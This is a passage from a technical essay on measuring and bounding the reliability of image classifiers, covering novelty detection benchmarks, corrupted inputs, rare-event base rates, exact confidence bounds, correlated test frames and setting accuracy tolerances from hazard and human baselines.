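| Unrelated photographs (extreme) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 75.8% |

The table includes the 99% columns because throwing away 5% of good food is usually unacceptable. Acceptance rates also vary widely within a single group. When sorting almonds at the 95% setting, GRAM accepted 31.6% of one class of glass shards, 57.6% of cigarette butts and 90.6% of wood pellets. A factory that relied on the 19.8% average for non-food would greatly underestimate the share of wood pellets accepted.

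A detector's rank in one field is also a poor guide to its rank in another. Krumpl and colleagues found that methods developed on ImageNet did relatively poorly on their uniform, single-object pictures. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, concludes that existing detectors largely fail to transfer to materials data.

### Two ways to get the test wrong

Some detectors are trained on examples of novel inputs, and their scores can look very good. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, checked what such a detector learns. They fitted a linear detector on known images and part of one novel dataset, then tested it on the rest of that dataset. They repeated the test after fitting the detector only on other novel datasets.

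| Known classes | AUROC, same novel dataset in training | AUROC, that dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the second figure is worse than the 80.8% from a score that used no novel examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. That may be what a factory needs if wood pellets are its only problem, but the 94.5% is little guide to how well the detector would catch cigarette butts. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem.

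A tester can also make a detector look worse than it is. An easy way to imitate novelty is to declare an existing class "novel", but the tester then has to remove that class from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a document test in which memos were supposed to be novel although the model had trained on them. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, because it correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

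### Novel objects in noise and fog

Most of these tests use clean pictures. In use, fog covers the tanks as well as the harvesters, and the detector has to distinguish a known object in fog from an object the classifier was never taught. Some tests, called full-spectrum, therefore count a corrupted picture of a known object as known. That is the right choice for a reliance limit if the classifier still works in that fog.

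*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 to both known and novel pictures. The table shows averages over five novel datasets.

| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 38.3% | 68.9% |
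| Mahalanobis distance | 80.6% | 26.3% | 79.2% | 97.8% |
| DART, their own method | 96.1% | 89.1% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

An AUROC of 26.3% means that when a known picture is paired with a novel one, the Mahalanobis distance is larger for the known picture in about three pairs out of four, so the known picture is rated as more foreign. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because the averages learned from clean training pictures no longer match the corrupted ones. The reversal did not occur on CIFAR-100 with a different network, where the AUROC of the same score fell from 70.0% to 59.2%, which is poor but still above chance.

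The miss rates on corrupted pictures may also make the detector look better than it would be in real use. Testers computing FPR95 normally set the threshold on the test's known pictures, which here are corrupted. An operator who set the threshold in clear weather would keep it when fog arrived, and the detector might then flag far more than 5% of the tanks. A tester should therefore report how often the detector misses unknown objects in fog, and how often it flags known ones, at the threshold operators will use.

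DART avoids relying on old averages by updating them as inputs arrive. It keeps one running average of the features of inputs it takes to be known and another for those it takes to be novel. Each new input gets the score

S(x) = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_novel)

where the d's are its distances from the two averages. An input at distance 2 from the known average and 6 from the novel one scores 0.75. Both averages can drift with the weather, and DART uses several layers of the network because different corruptions damage different layers.

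However, the method needs novel inputs to learn from, and half of every batch in the main tests was novel. Lee and colleagues report that it still works when 1% of inputs are novel, given a suitable start. When they mixed all five novel datasets, its AUROC dropped to 68.1%. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a camera on one stretch of road but less so for a drone that moves between countries.

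### When novel inputs are rare

Novel inputs may be far rarer than 1%. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel, and that a detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 known ones. It raises 80 + 4,995 = 5,075 flags. Only about 1.6% of these are correct, and the detector misses 20 novel inputs.

As with the earlier tank alarms, the share of flags that are right depends on how common the target is. It would be 94% if half the test inputs were novel. AUROC would be the same whether novel inputs were common or rare. If only 0.1% of inputs were novel, a detector that never flagged anything would have a plain accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 95.0% for this one.

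If a person needs ten seconds to check each flag, 5,075 flags take about 14 hours. Only one flag in 63 is genuine, so the checker may well start dismissing them. Raising the share of known inputs that pass reduces the work but lets more novel inputs through. GRAM's average results on non-food items are close to this example, so they show how large this trade-off is.

| Known inputs accepted | Known inputs flagged | Novel inputs caught | Novel inputs passed | Flags that are right |
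|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4,995 | 80 | 20 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 999 | 63 | 37 | 5.9% |

Which row is better depends on the use. If each novel input that passes could put glass in someone's food, 14 hours of checking may be worthwhile, and no checking is needed if a machine discards every flagged item. If a flag stops a vehicle on a motorway, even 999 false flags are probably too many.

### Can a detector learn novelty without seeing it?

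Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether more training data would eventually solve the problem. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known inputs, can get as close as one likes to the lowest error its type of model allows, given enough data. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and novel inputs in a stated set.

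Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs under every possible condition, because known and novel inputs may overlap. A known truck and an untaught vehicle may produce identical pictures. The best answer then depends on which is more common, and pictures of known trucks contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable when known and novel inputs never overlap, because the same training pictures are compatible with many different novel classes.

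They did find favourable cases, including images that clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, defined one such case precisely. If every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every possible known input, the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example without ever accepting a novel input. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all known inputs. Without such a gap or some other helpful structure, knowing that the two groups don't overlap isn't enough.

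Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort. That is plausible for distinguishing plants from ImageNet's classes. But a user can't measure the gap to a class that nobody has seen, so the positive theorem can't support a limit until someone justifies its assumption. The negative theorems are no reason to give up on detecting wood pellets, because they rule out success across a range of possibilities and don't predict the miss rate for any one of them.

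Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that softmax scores, energy scores and feature distances do not measure whether an input belongs to a new class. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature distances measure whether the input has unusual features. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

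Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as novel with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Familiar pictures can also be mistaken for novel ones. When ImageNet pictures contain several known objects, a model is unsure how to label them, and its uncertainty barely separated them from novel pictures (AUROC around 60%).

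They then estimated how much of the error a better score could remove. For each novel dataset, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel pictures, although ordinary detectors have no access to the novel ones. On a difficult near-novelty set, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect, even with features from a very large model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Ordinary detectors did much worse. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by over ten points on average, but the features that helped with one novel dataset hurt on others.

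An "anything else" class trained on examples can still miss some foreign objects. Li and colleagues added one to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be unsure about a large set of outside pictures improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known objects by more than ten points. A classifier trained this way could therefore be better at flagging harvesters as foreign but worse at recognising tanks in fog.

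Despite the objection, a detector with a 1.2% miss rate on plants is useful to anyone worried about plants. But the objection explains why that figure can't be extended to other things. Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that detectors lack knowledge of what to look for. They gave eight models that match pictures to text a list of likely outside classes written by another AI model, and the average miss rate on their hard set was 58.6%. When they supplied the correct names of the novel classes instead, the rate fell to 13.8%.

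### Limits that the evidence can support

The safest limit controls what reaches the classifier. A sorting machine that receives almonds from one inspected supplier will get fewer objects it wasn't trained on than one that takes mixed deliveries, whichever detector it uses. A drone unit can restrict a tank recogniser to an area for which the unit has a recent list of the vehicles present. Such limits depend on evidence about the supply or the area, and they fail when that evidence goes out of date.

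Where foreign objects can still reach the classifier, the limit can include a reject option with a measured miss rate for each named kind. A hypothetical limit might read: "In clear daylight, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles, the detector misses 8% of harvesters and 35% of fire engines. A person checks every detection in farming areas. Nobody may rely on the recogniser near an airfield, where fire engines are common." The named kinds should also include known vehicles seen from angles missing from the training library, because Shaya's radar network mostly mistook these vehicles for other types.

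The same limit should cover only the new kinds of input that were tested. If the test included no bridge-laying vehicles, neither the 8% for harvesters nor the average over all the kinds tested is an estimate for them. When the detector doesn't flag a bridge-laying vehicle, the user should not take that as evidence that it is a tank or a truck.

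## How many tests each condition needs

A tank recogniser that classifies all ten foggy test images correctly could still be wrong about a quarter of the time in fog. A classifier with 75% accuracy would get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts, so ten correct answers can't rule out that accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone setting a limit therefore needs to know how many tests each condition requires, and what to do if they can't run them all.

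### The exact bound

The lower confidence bound is the accuracy that the test results support at a stated confidence. The exact version is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. For k correct answers in n tests, a tester calculates it as follows.

1. Suppose that the true accuracy is some low value p.
2. Calculate the chance that a classifier this accurate would get k or more of the n tests right.
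3. If that chance is below 5%, reject p as too low.
4. Raise p until the chance reaches 5%. That value is the lower bound at 95% confidence.

In symbols, the bound is the p that solves

Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are correct. If there are no errors, only the last term of the sum remains:

pⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln p

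For p = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so 59 correct answers in a row support 95% accuracy. For p = 0.99 it gives 298.1, so 299 correct answers in a row are needed to support 99% accuracy. Each error raises the number of tests required.

| Errors | Tests to support 90% | Tests to support 95% | Tests to support 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The plan in the top row needs the fewest tests, but it fails many good classifiers. One with a true accuracy of 99% gets all 59 right only 55% of the time. It has an 87% chance of passing if the tester plans 124 tests and allows two errors. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand. A tester who responds to one error in 59 tests by running another 34 and switching to the second row gives a classifier with exactly 95% accuracy a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

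The "plus or minus" formula is unsafe for such small samples. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated it for highly accurate classifiers with fewer than 50 tests. Its nominal 95% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less. If the classifier makes no errors in the tests, the formula gives a margin of zero. Clopper-Pearson intervals always contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Some alternatives are slightly narrower but can fall a little short of 95%, so Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for setting a limit.

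The 1,024 combinations in the tank recogniser's hypothetical grid would need 306,176 tests at 299 per cell, or 60,416 at 59 per cell. These numbers give 95% confidence in each cell separately. To be 95% confident in all the cells at once, a tester could divide the 5% risk among them, which raises the number of tests needed for 99% accuracy to 988 per cell. Testing severities in a fixed order can avoid some of that increase.

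### A person detector in fog at dawn

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a person detector on pictures from BDD100K, a collection of American driving footage, and sorted the results by weather and time of day. Each labelled person counted as one test, which the detector passed if it found that person. The exact intervals in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Condition | People | Found | Share found | Exact 95% interval |
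|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% | 8–45% |

The pooled figure is precise, but it is almost useless for judging detection in fog at dawn or dusk, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in that condition. The interval for that condition is 37 points wide, but all of it lies below 50%, so 22 tests are enough to refuse reliance if the intended use requires the detector to find 90% of people.

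Rejecting a classifier can take very few tests when its performance is far below the requirement. A detector that finds 90% of people misses two in a row only 1% of the time, so two misses in two planned tests would be enough to reject the claim that a detector meets that rate. Supporting the claim takes at least 29 successes. A tester with little bad-weather data may therefore be able to rule out the worst conditions quickly and spend the remaining effort on conditions where the classifier has a chance of passing.

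Herd and colleagues describe uncertainty differently, using a system called subjective logic. If the detector found r people and missed s, they calculate

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated share found = r / (r + s + 2) + a × u

Here a is the prior, the share the engineer would expect without any tests, and u is the weight the prior still has after the tests. The 2 makes the prior count as much as two tests. With a = 0.5, the foggy result becomes 5/24 + 0.5 × 2/24, or 25%, and u is 2/24, or about 0.083. On the pooled data, u is about 0.0001.

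The value u = 0.083 depends only on the number of tests and would be the same if the detector had found all 22 people, so it is not a margin of error of eight points. The probability distribution behind the estimate gives a range, with 95% of its weight between about 10% and 44%, close to the exact interval. A tester using this method should publish that range alongside u.

The prior matters most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues changed it from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for clear daytime stayed at 65%, while the estimate for fog rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. No prior in that range would make the detector acceptable in fog. But the test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates that the detector would find 33% of such trucks. That is better than concluding 0% from one test, but with a prior of 0.9 the estimate would have been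 60%. The exact interval runs from 0% to 97.5%, which makes it clearer that the true rate is unknown.

Misrecorded conditions can do more damage than a poor prior. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other conditions to imitate a faulty weather label. The estimates for those conditions rose, especially for fog at dawn or dusk, which had few genuine results to dilute the mistakes. If 1% of the clear-day people were mislabelled as foggy, they would add about 42 people to the foggy count, of whom the detector found 28. The foggy result would rise from 23% to 52% (33 out of 64). By the formula, u would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong figure would look better supported. Checking the weather label of every picture in a rare condition takes little work compared with collecting more pictures.

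When the condition is uncertain, the method can split a test result between the possible conditions. If a picture has an 80% chance of showing rain, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. This avoids assigning the whole result to the wrong condition, but it still mixes evidence from the two, and it works only if the 80% estimate is realistic.

### Frames and people that repeat each other

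The exact bound assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the probability of another. Results for people in the same picture aren't independent, because those people share the same fog, camera and light. This may affect the CUBICS test when pictures show crowds. Repeated frames don't affect it, because BDD100K's picture labels come from one frame of each 40-second video, according to Dataset Ninja.

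Suppose the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk stood in only five pictures, and the detector found everyone in one picture and nobody in the other four. That would amount to one success in five tests, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 72%. This would still be enough to reject a detector that has to find 90% of people, but no longer enough to show that fog at dawn or dusk is worse than average, because the interval would include the pooled 65%.

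Consecutive video frames repeat each other even more. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a distant black car that a laser-based detector missed for three frames and then detected again. If the detector missed 5% of cars independently in each frame, the chance of three misses in a row would be 1 in 8,000. Under that assumption, a tracking program would calculate an 11% probability that the car was still there. Allowing for persistent misses raises it to 87.5%. The cause of an error affects how long it lasts. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, treats errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface, which stays the same in every frame.

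Statisticians measure the cost with an effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between results within a clip. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the classifier gets each clip entirely right or entirely wrong. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 tests per group and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual number of tests.

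In a hypothetical test with ten foggy clips of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 15.5, so the 300 frames are worth only about 19 independent tests. If the classifier gets every frame right, the exact bound supports 85% accuracy, rather than the 99% that 300 independent tests would support.

That 85% is approximate. A beta-binomial model, which lets accuracy vary from clip to clip, gives about 93% for the same clips and correlation. The results differ because the correlation alone doesn't determine how likely a perfect run is. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from data with no errors, and has to take it from other tests. The safest assumption is to count each clip as a single test, which would reduce the supported accuracy to 74%.

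Adding more frames from the same clips barely helps. A derivation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that one clip is worth at most 1/ρ independent tests. At ρ = 0.5, ten clips are worth at most 20 tests, however long they are. One frame from each of 59 separate clips would be far better. In simulations for *Social Signal Bench* (2026), a video and audio benchmark, the margin of error also depended on the number of recordings, falling from 17 points with 10 recordings to 9 points with 40.

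When a test contains errors, a tester can estimate the margin by resampling whole clips. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did this for 27,000 trials from 704 videos, drawing 704 videos at random with repeats and recalculating the result 10,000 times. This works less well with few groups. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole people contained the true value less than 90% of the time. An interval adjusted for both the effective sample size and the number of people contained it 94.7% of the time with 20 people. Resampling also fails when there are no errors, because every new sample is perfect too. Anglin addresses this by adding an artificial person with one success and one failure before resampling.

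A tester also shouldn't take an effective sample size calculated for one question and use it for another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data gave as much information as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median, and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Errors may be more strongly correlated in fog than in clear weather, so a correlation measured in clear weather could be too low for fog.

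Long runs without failure deserve particular caution. If an assessor assumes that the tests are independent, confidence rises towards certainty with each success. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that under a conservative analysis that allows for doubt about independence, confidence rises more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A likely reason is that a very long run of successes also suggests that the tests are repeating one another.

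### Testing pairs of factors

The 16 combinations that cover every pairing of levels in the tank recogniser's grid would need 4,784 tests at 299 each, instead of 306,176. Testing only these combinations assumes that one or two factors cause any serious loss of accuracy, whatever the levels of the others.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much such a selection can miss. They gave models questions about pictures, damaging the picture in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under every kind of damage applied alone. In one case, slight blur and a few misread letters each left the answer unchanged, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

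| Which 25 combinations the tester tries | Affected questions found, two Qwen models |
|---|---|
| A set that covers every pairing | 53–57% |
| The strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Those that most often caused failures in other models | about 80% |

The method that covers every pairing did worst of the three, probably because many of its tests use mild damage. The last method needs complete results from other models, which take a lot of work to collect, but a developer who has tested earlier versions may already have them.

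These misses matter less for a limit on average accuracy than they appear to in the table. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so most affected questions failed under only a few of the 400 combinations. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to search for bad combinations, but passing it doesn't establish an accuracy for the 1,008 untested tank cells.

### Borrowing from similar conditions

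Another way to reduce the number of tests is to estimate accuracy in one condition from results in similar ones. Suppose a classifier gets 95% right at noon in clear air, 85% at noon in fog and 90% at dusk in clear air. If fog always lowers accuracy by ten points and dusk always lowers it by five, accuracy in fog at dusk should be 80%, even if nobody has tested that combination.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a more careful version to check whether AI systems treat groups of people fairly. In their main example, a test set of 5,000 hospital patients divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex, but eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients. Applied to weather, their model would be

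accuracy = average + effect of fog + effect of dusk + extra effect of fog at dusk

The method fits all the groups together and penalises large effects. With no penalty, it reproduces the separate result for each group, and with a very large penalty, it gives every group the same average. It chooses a penalty in between by checking predictions on held-out data. Groups with few tests have little influence on the fit, so their estimates depend heavily on the groups that resemble them.

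This reduced the estimation error considerably, especially in groups of 25 patients or fewer. Herlihy and colleagues also obtained confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, which still contained the true value about as often as they should. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of tests, a 20% reduction has the same effect as running about 56% more tests, which is useful but not enough to reduce 299 tests to 20.

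Borrowing from other conditions can make a bad condition look ordinary. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) explains that in many such methods, a single estimate of how much groups differ controls how strongly every group's estimate moves towards the overall average. The person detector succeeded in 5 of 22 tests in fog at dawn or dusk, or 23%. If an engineer gave its pooled result of 65% the weight of 100 tests, the estimate for that condition would become (5 + 65) / 122, or 57%. If the detector really is much worse in that condition than in the rest, 23% is closer to the truth.

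Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether extra effects for combined conditions, such as fog at dusk, improve the fit. If one clearly does, the tester has reason not to add the separate losses for fog and dusk. But in small samples, failing to find such an effect is only weak evidence that none exists. When they compared the share of patients in each group that the system wrongly left out of a care programme, they found no significant differences and concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the groups differed. A borrowed estimate is therefore a much weaker reason to permit reliance on the classifier in a condition than to test that condition next.

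### Testing in proportion to use

If the limit concerns only the average error rate, a tester can draw inputs in the proportions expected in use. Then 299 correct answers in a row support an average accuracy of 99%, without 299 tests in every cell. But if fog makes up 1% of use, only about three of those tests will be in fog, and three correct answers support just 37% accuracy there. This approach is suitable only if the proportions are known and stable, and if frequent successes in clear air can make up for rare failures in fog. A guarantee of good average accuracy over a year may be the wrong one for a drone that passes over a school on a foggy day.

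The average also becomes unreliable when the mix of conditions changes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out how far a bound can rise for systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. Their method starts from a series of tests without a single failure. If class i had nᵢ tests and its unknown failure rate is qᵢ, then at confidence 1 − α the results allow approximately

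q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … + qₘnₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

This works like a shared budget. The average failure rate in use is q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₘpₘ, where pᵢ is how often class i occurs. It is highest when all the failures that the budget allows fall in the class with the most use per test, so

average failure rate ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest pᵢ/nᵢ

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3. In their example, five classes shared 3,000 tests, and the rarest had six tests and made up 0.2% of use. While use matches the tests, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/3,000 for every class, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows to 10.2% of use, the formula gives 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, which is still forty times the original bound. The bound rises even though the system hasn't changed, because six tests without failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in a class that now makes up about a tenth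 of use.

Running extra tests in rare classes is a precaution that takes little effort. With 300 more tests in the rarest class, the original bound still holds when that class's share rises. The worst case is then a similar rise in another class's share, which would multiply the bound by 2.3. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes, 1,500 in total, keeps the bound at the original 0.1% if any class's share rises by up to ten percentage points.

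The method assumes that the tests are independent, that every input belongs to one of the classes, and that the failure rate within each class stays the same. It also requires a run without failures, and few image classifiers could classify 3,000 varied pictures without an error. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring how often each class occurs in use and updating the estimated risk when the proportions change. This would detect that fog had become more common but would miss a new kind of fog.

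For a classifier that makes errors, a tester can bound the error rate in each condition separately, then weight the bounds by the new proportions of conditions. The invented classifier from the foggy coast made 18 errors in 900 clear images and 32 in 100 foggy ones. Its error rates are at most about 3.1% in clear air and 42.1% in fog, each at 97.5% confidence, so both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. On a coast where 60% of images are foggy, the average error rate is then at most 0.4 × 3.1% + 0.6 × 42.1%, or about 26.5%, while the direct estimate is 20%. Most of the gap comes from having only 100 foggy images, so a buyer on that coast should first ask for more foggy images to be tested.

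## Setting the limit from the measured curve

A lower confidence bound of 91% accuracy in light fog may be enough for counting parked trucks but not for warning a pilot, so a tester needs to set a minimum acceptable accuracy for each use. The tester should do this before looking at the degradation curve, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose a figure the classifier already meets. The minimum can be based on a hazard analysis, on how well people do on the same degraded images, or on the classifier's own accuracy in good conditions.

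### Working back from the hazard

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates how often a classifier is allowed to be wrong from the harm its errors could cause. The example is a camera used to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that software can warn the crew.

1. Engineers rate a malfunction of the warning as "minor", because pilots still look for the signs themselves. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours.
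2. A fault tree, which is a diagram of the component failures that could cause the malfunction, divides this allowance among the components. The sign detector may fail in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the software confirms the sign if at least six of them give a detection. Seven or more misses therefore mean no warning.
4. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of no warning is

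Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Setting this to 0.0002 gives p ≈ 12.4%, and Pai chooses 10% to leave a margin. An ordinary detector might meet this tolerance, even though the target for the system is very strict.

The weak point is the assumption that misses on successive images are independent. A detector that misses one sign in ten on all 12 images, and never misses the others, also has a miss rate of 10% per image, but it fails to warn for 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target of 0.02%. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, and argues that assuming independence is good enough for setting the requirement but not for verifying it. A tester should therefore also test whole approaches to a sign. Showing directly that a detector meets the 0.02% target would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

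The "minor" rating assumes that the pilot will probably see the sign, but fog hides the sign from the pilot as well as the camera. Engineers should redo the analysis for any condition that makes the pilot a less reliable backup, and in fog they might well need a stricter tolerance.

### Using people as the baseline

The title of the next source is close to a full statement of its requirement. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed damaged pictures to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained a car. The team measured the damage as

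Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A Δv of 0 means no visible damage and 1 means that nothing useful is left. For each kind of damage, they looked for the Δv at which human accuracy dropped significantly. On ImageNet pictures it was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and only 0.48 for random changes of colour.

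Within that range, the classifier had to be as accurate on damaged pictures as on undamaged ones. None of the 13 models tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, although some came very close. ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on noisy versions, a loss few users would care about. But because the requirement uses average accuracy over the whole range, good results on slightly damaged pictures can make up for bad results on heavily damaged ones.

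Hu and colleagues kept the viewing time short to make the comparison with machines fair. An analyst who can study an image for a minute can presumably cope with more damage than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second, so an experiment meant to set a tolerance would do better to give people as long as the real job allows. An experiment with few participants may also fail to detect a real drop in human accuracy and so make the tolerated range too wide.

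*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports full accuracy curves for people and models, based on 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of image damage and 16 classes of object. As damage increased, human accuracy fell slowly at first and then, past a turning point, much faster. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of damage.

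People did about equally well with Gaussian and uniform noise, but when the noise was heavy, the models did better with uniform noise. A single human baseline for "noise" may therefore be fine, but the classifier needs a separate test for each type.

### Allowing a margin below the clean score

The easiest tolerance to set is a fixed loss from the score in good conditions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, did this for a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Their limit was the strongest noise at which the model's average path error stayed within 15% of its error on clean images. This was 50 on a scale they tested at 10, 30, 50 and 70. They describe the 15% as "reasonable but arbitrary".

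On the clips sorted by manoeuvre, the average error at noise level 70 was 2.214 metres, five millimetres over the budget of 2.209 metres. A budget of 16% would have allowed that error and raised the limit to the top of the tested range.

Limits were also set for separate manoeuvres, but they were based on averages instead of confidence bounds. Lane keeping got a limit of 50 with a 95% interval from 10 to 70, so a cautious reader would use 10. Stop signals got a looser limit of 70, although failures there were worse. When noise, fog or a change of brightness altered the model's stated reasoning, 11.8% of stop-signal cases fell into the two most severe groups of path error, compared with 2.9% of lane-keeping cases. The percentage budget could not account for this difference in severity.

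A poor classifier can also pass a margin test, because the margin limits only the drop in accuracy. With a margin of five points, a classifier that scores 98% in clear air can fall to 93% and still pass, and one that scores 80% can fall to 75%. A margin is useful for detecting that something has changed, and testers can sometimes check it without labels, but it is the weakest of these options as a reason to permit reliance.

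### Separate tolerances for misses and false alarms

In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for small drones. As the simulated fog thickened, recall, the share of drones found, fell steeply for detectors trained on clear images, while precision, the share of detections that are right, stayed fairly stable. A tester who set a tolerance only for false alarms could have approved these detectors for use in fog where they missed most of the drones.

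*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) gives the likely mechanism for missed detections. Fog lowers the contrast between the drone and the sky, so the detector's confidence falls below its threshold and it misses the drone. Lowering the threshold would recover some detections but cause more false alarms, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate both have to be measured at the threshold operators will use.

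Misses and false alarms seldom do the same harm. In Pai's example, a missed sign can let an aircraft enter a prohibited area, while a false alarm interrupts the crew. Pai sets a figure only for misses and says that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the probabilities of the two errors as separate unknowns throughout its safety assessment.

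When a classifier must meet both tolerances at a given severity, neither test needs a higher confidence level. A classifier that truly exceeds one tolerance can be approved only if it passes that test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Testing from mild to severe

Once the tolerance is set, the tester lists the severities from mild to severe before seeing any results, tests them in that order, and stops at the first one where the lower confidence bound on accuracy falls below the required level. The limit is the last severity that passed.

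Suppose a tank recogniser must be right at least 90% of the time. The tester has 600 independent images at each of six fog levels and calculates exact one-sided 95% bounds.

| Fog level | Correct | Measured accuracy | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 588 | 98.0% | 96.8% | pass |
| 2 | 582 | 97.0% | 95.6% | pass |
| 3 | 570 | 95.0% | 93.3% | pass |
| 4 | 556 | 92.7% | 90.7% | pass |
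| 5 | 546 | 91.0% | 88.8% | stop |
| 6 | 480 | 80.0% | 77.1% | not approved |

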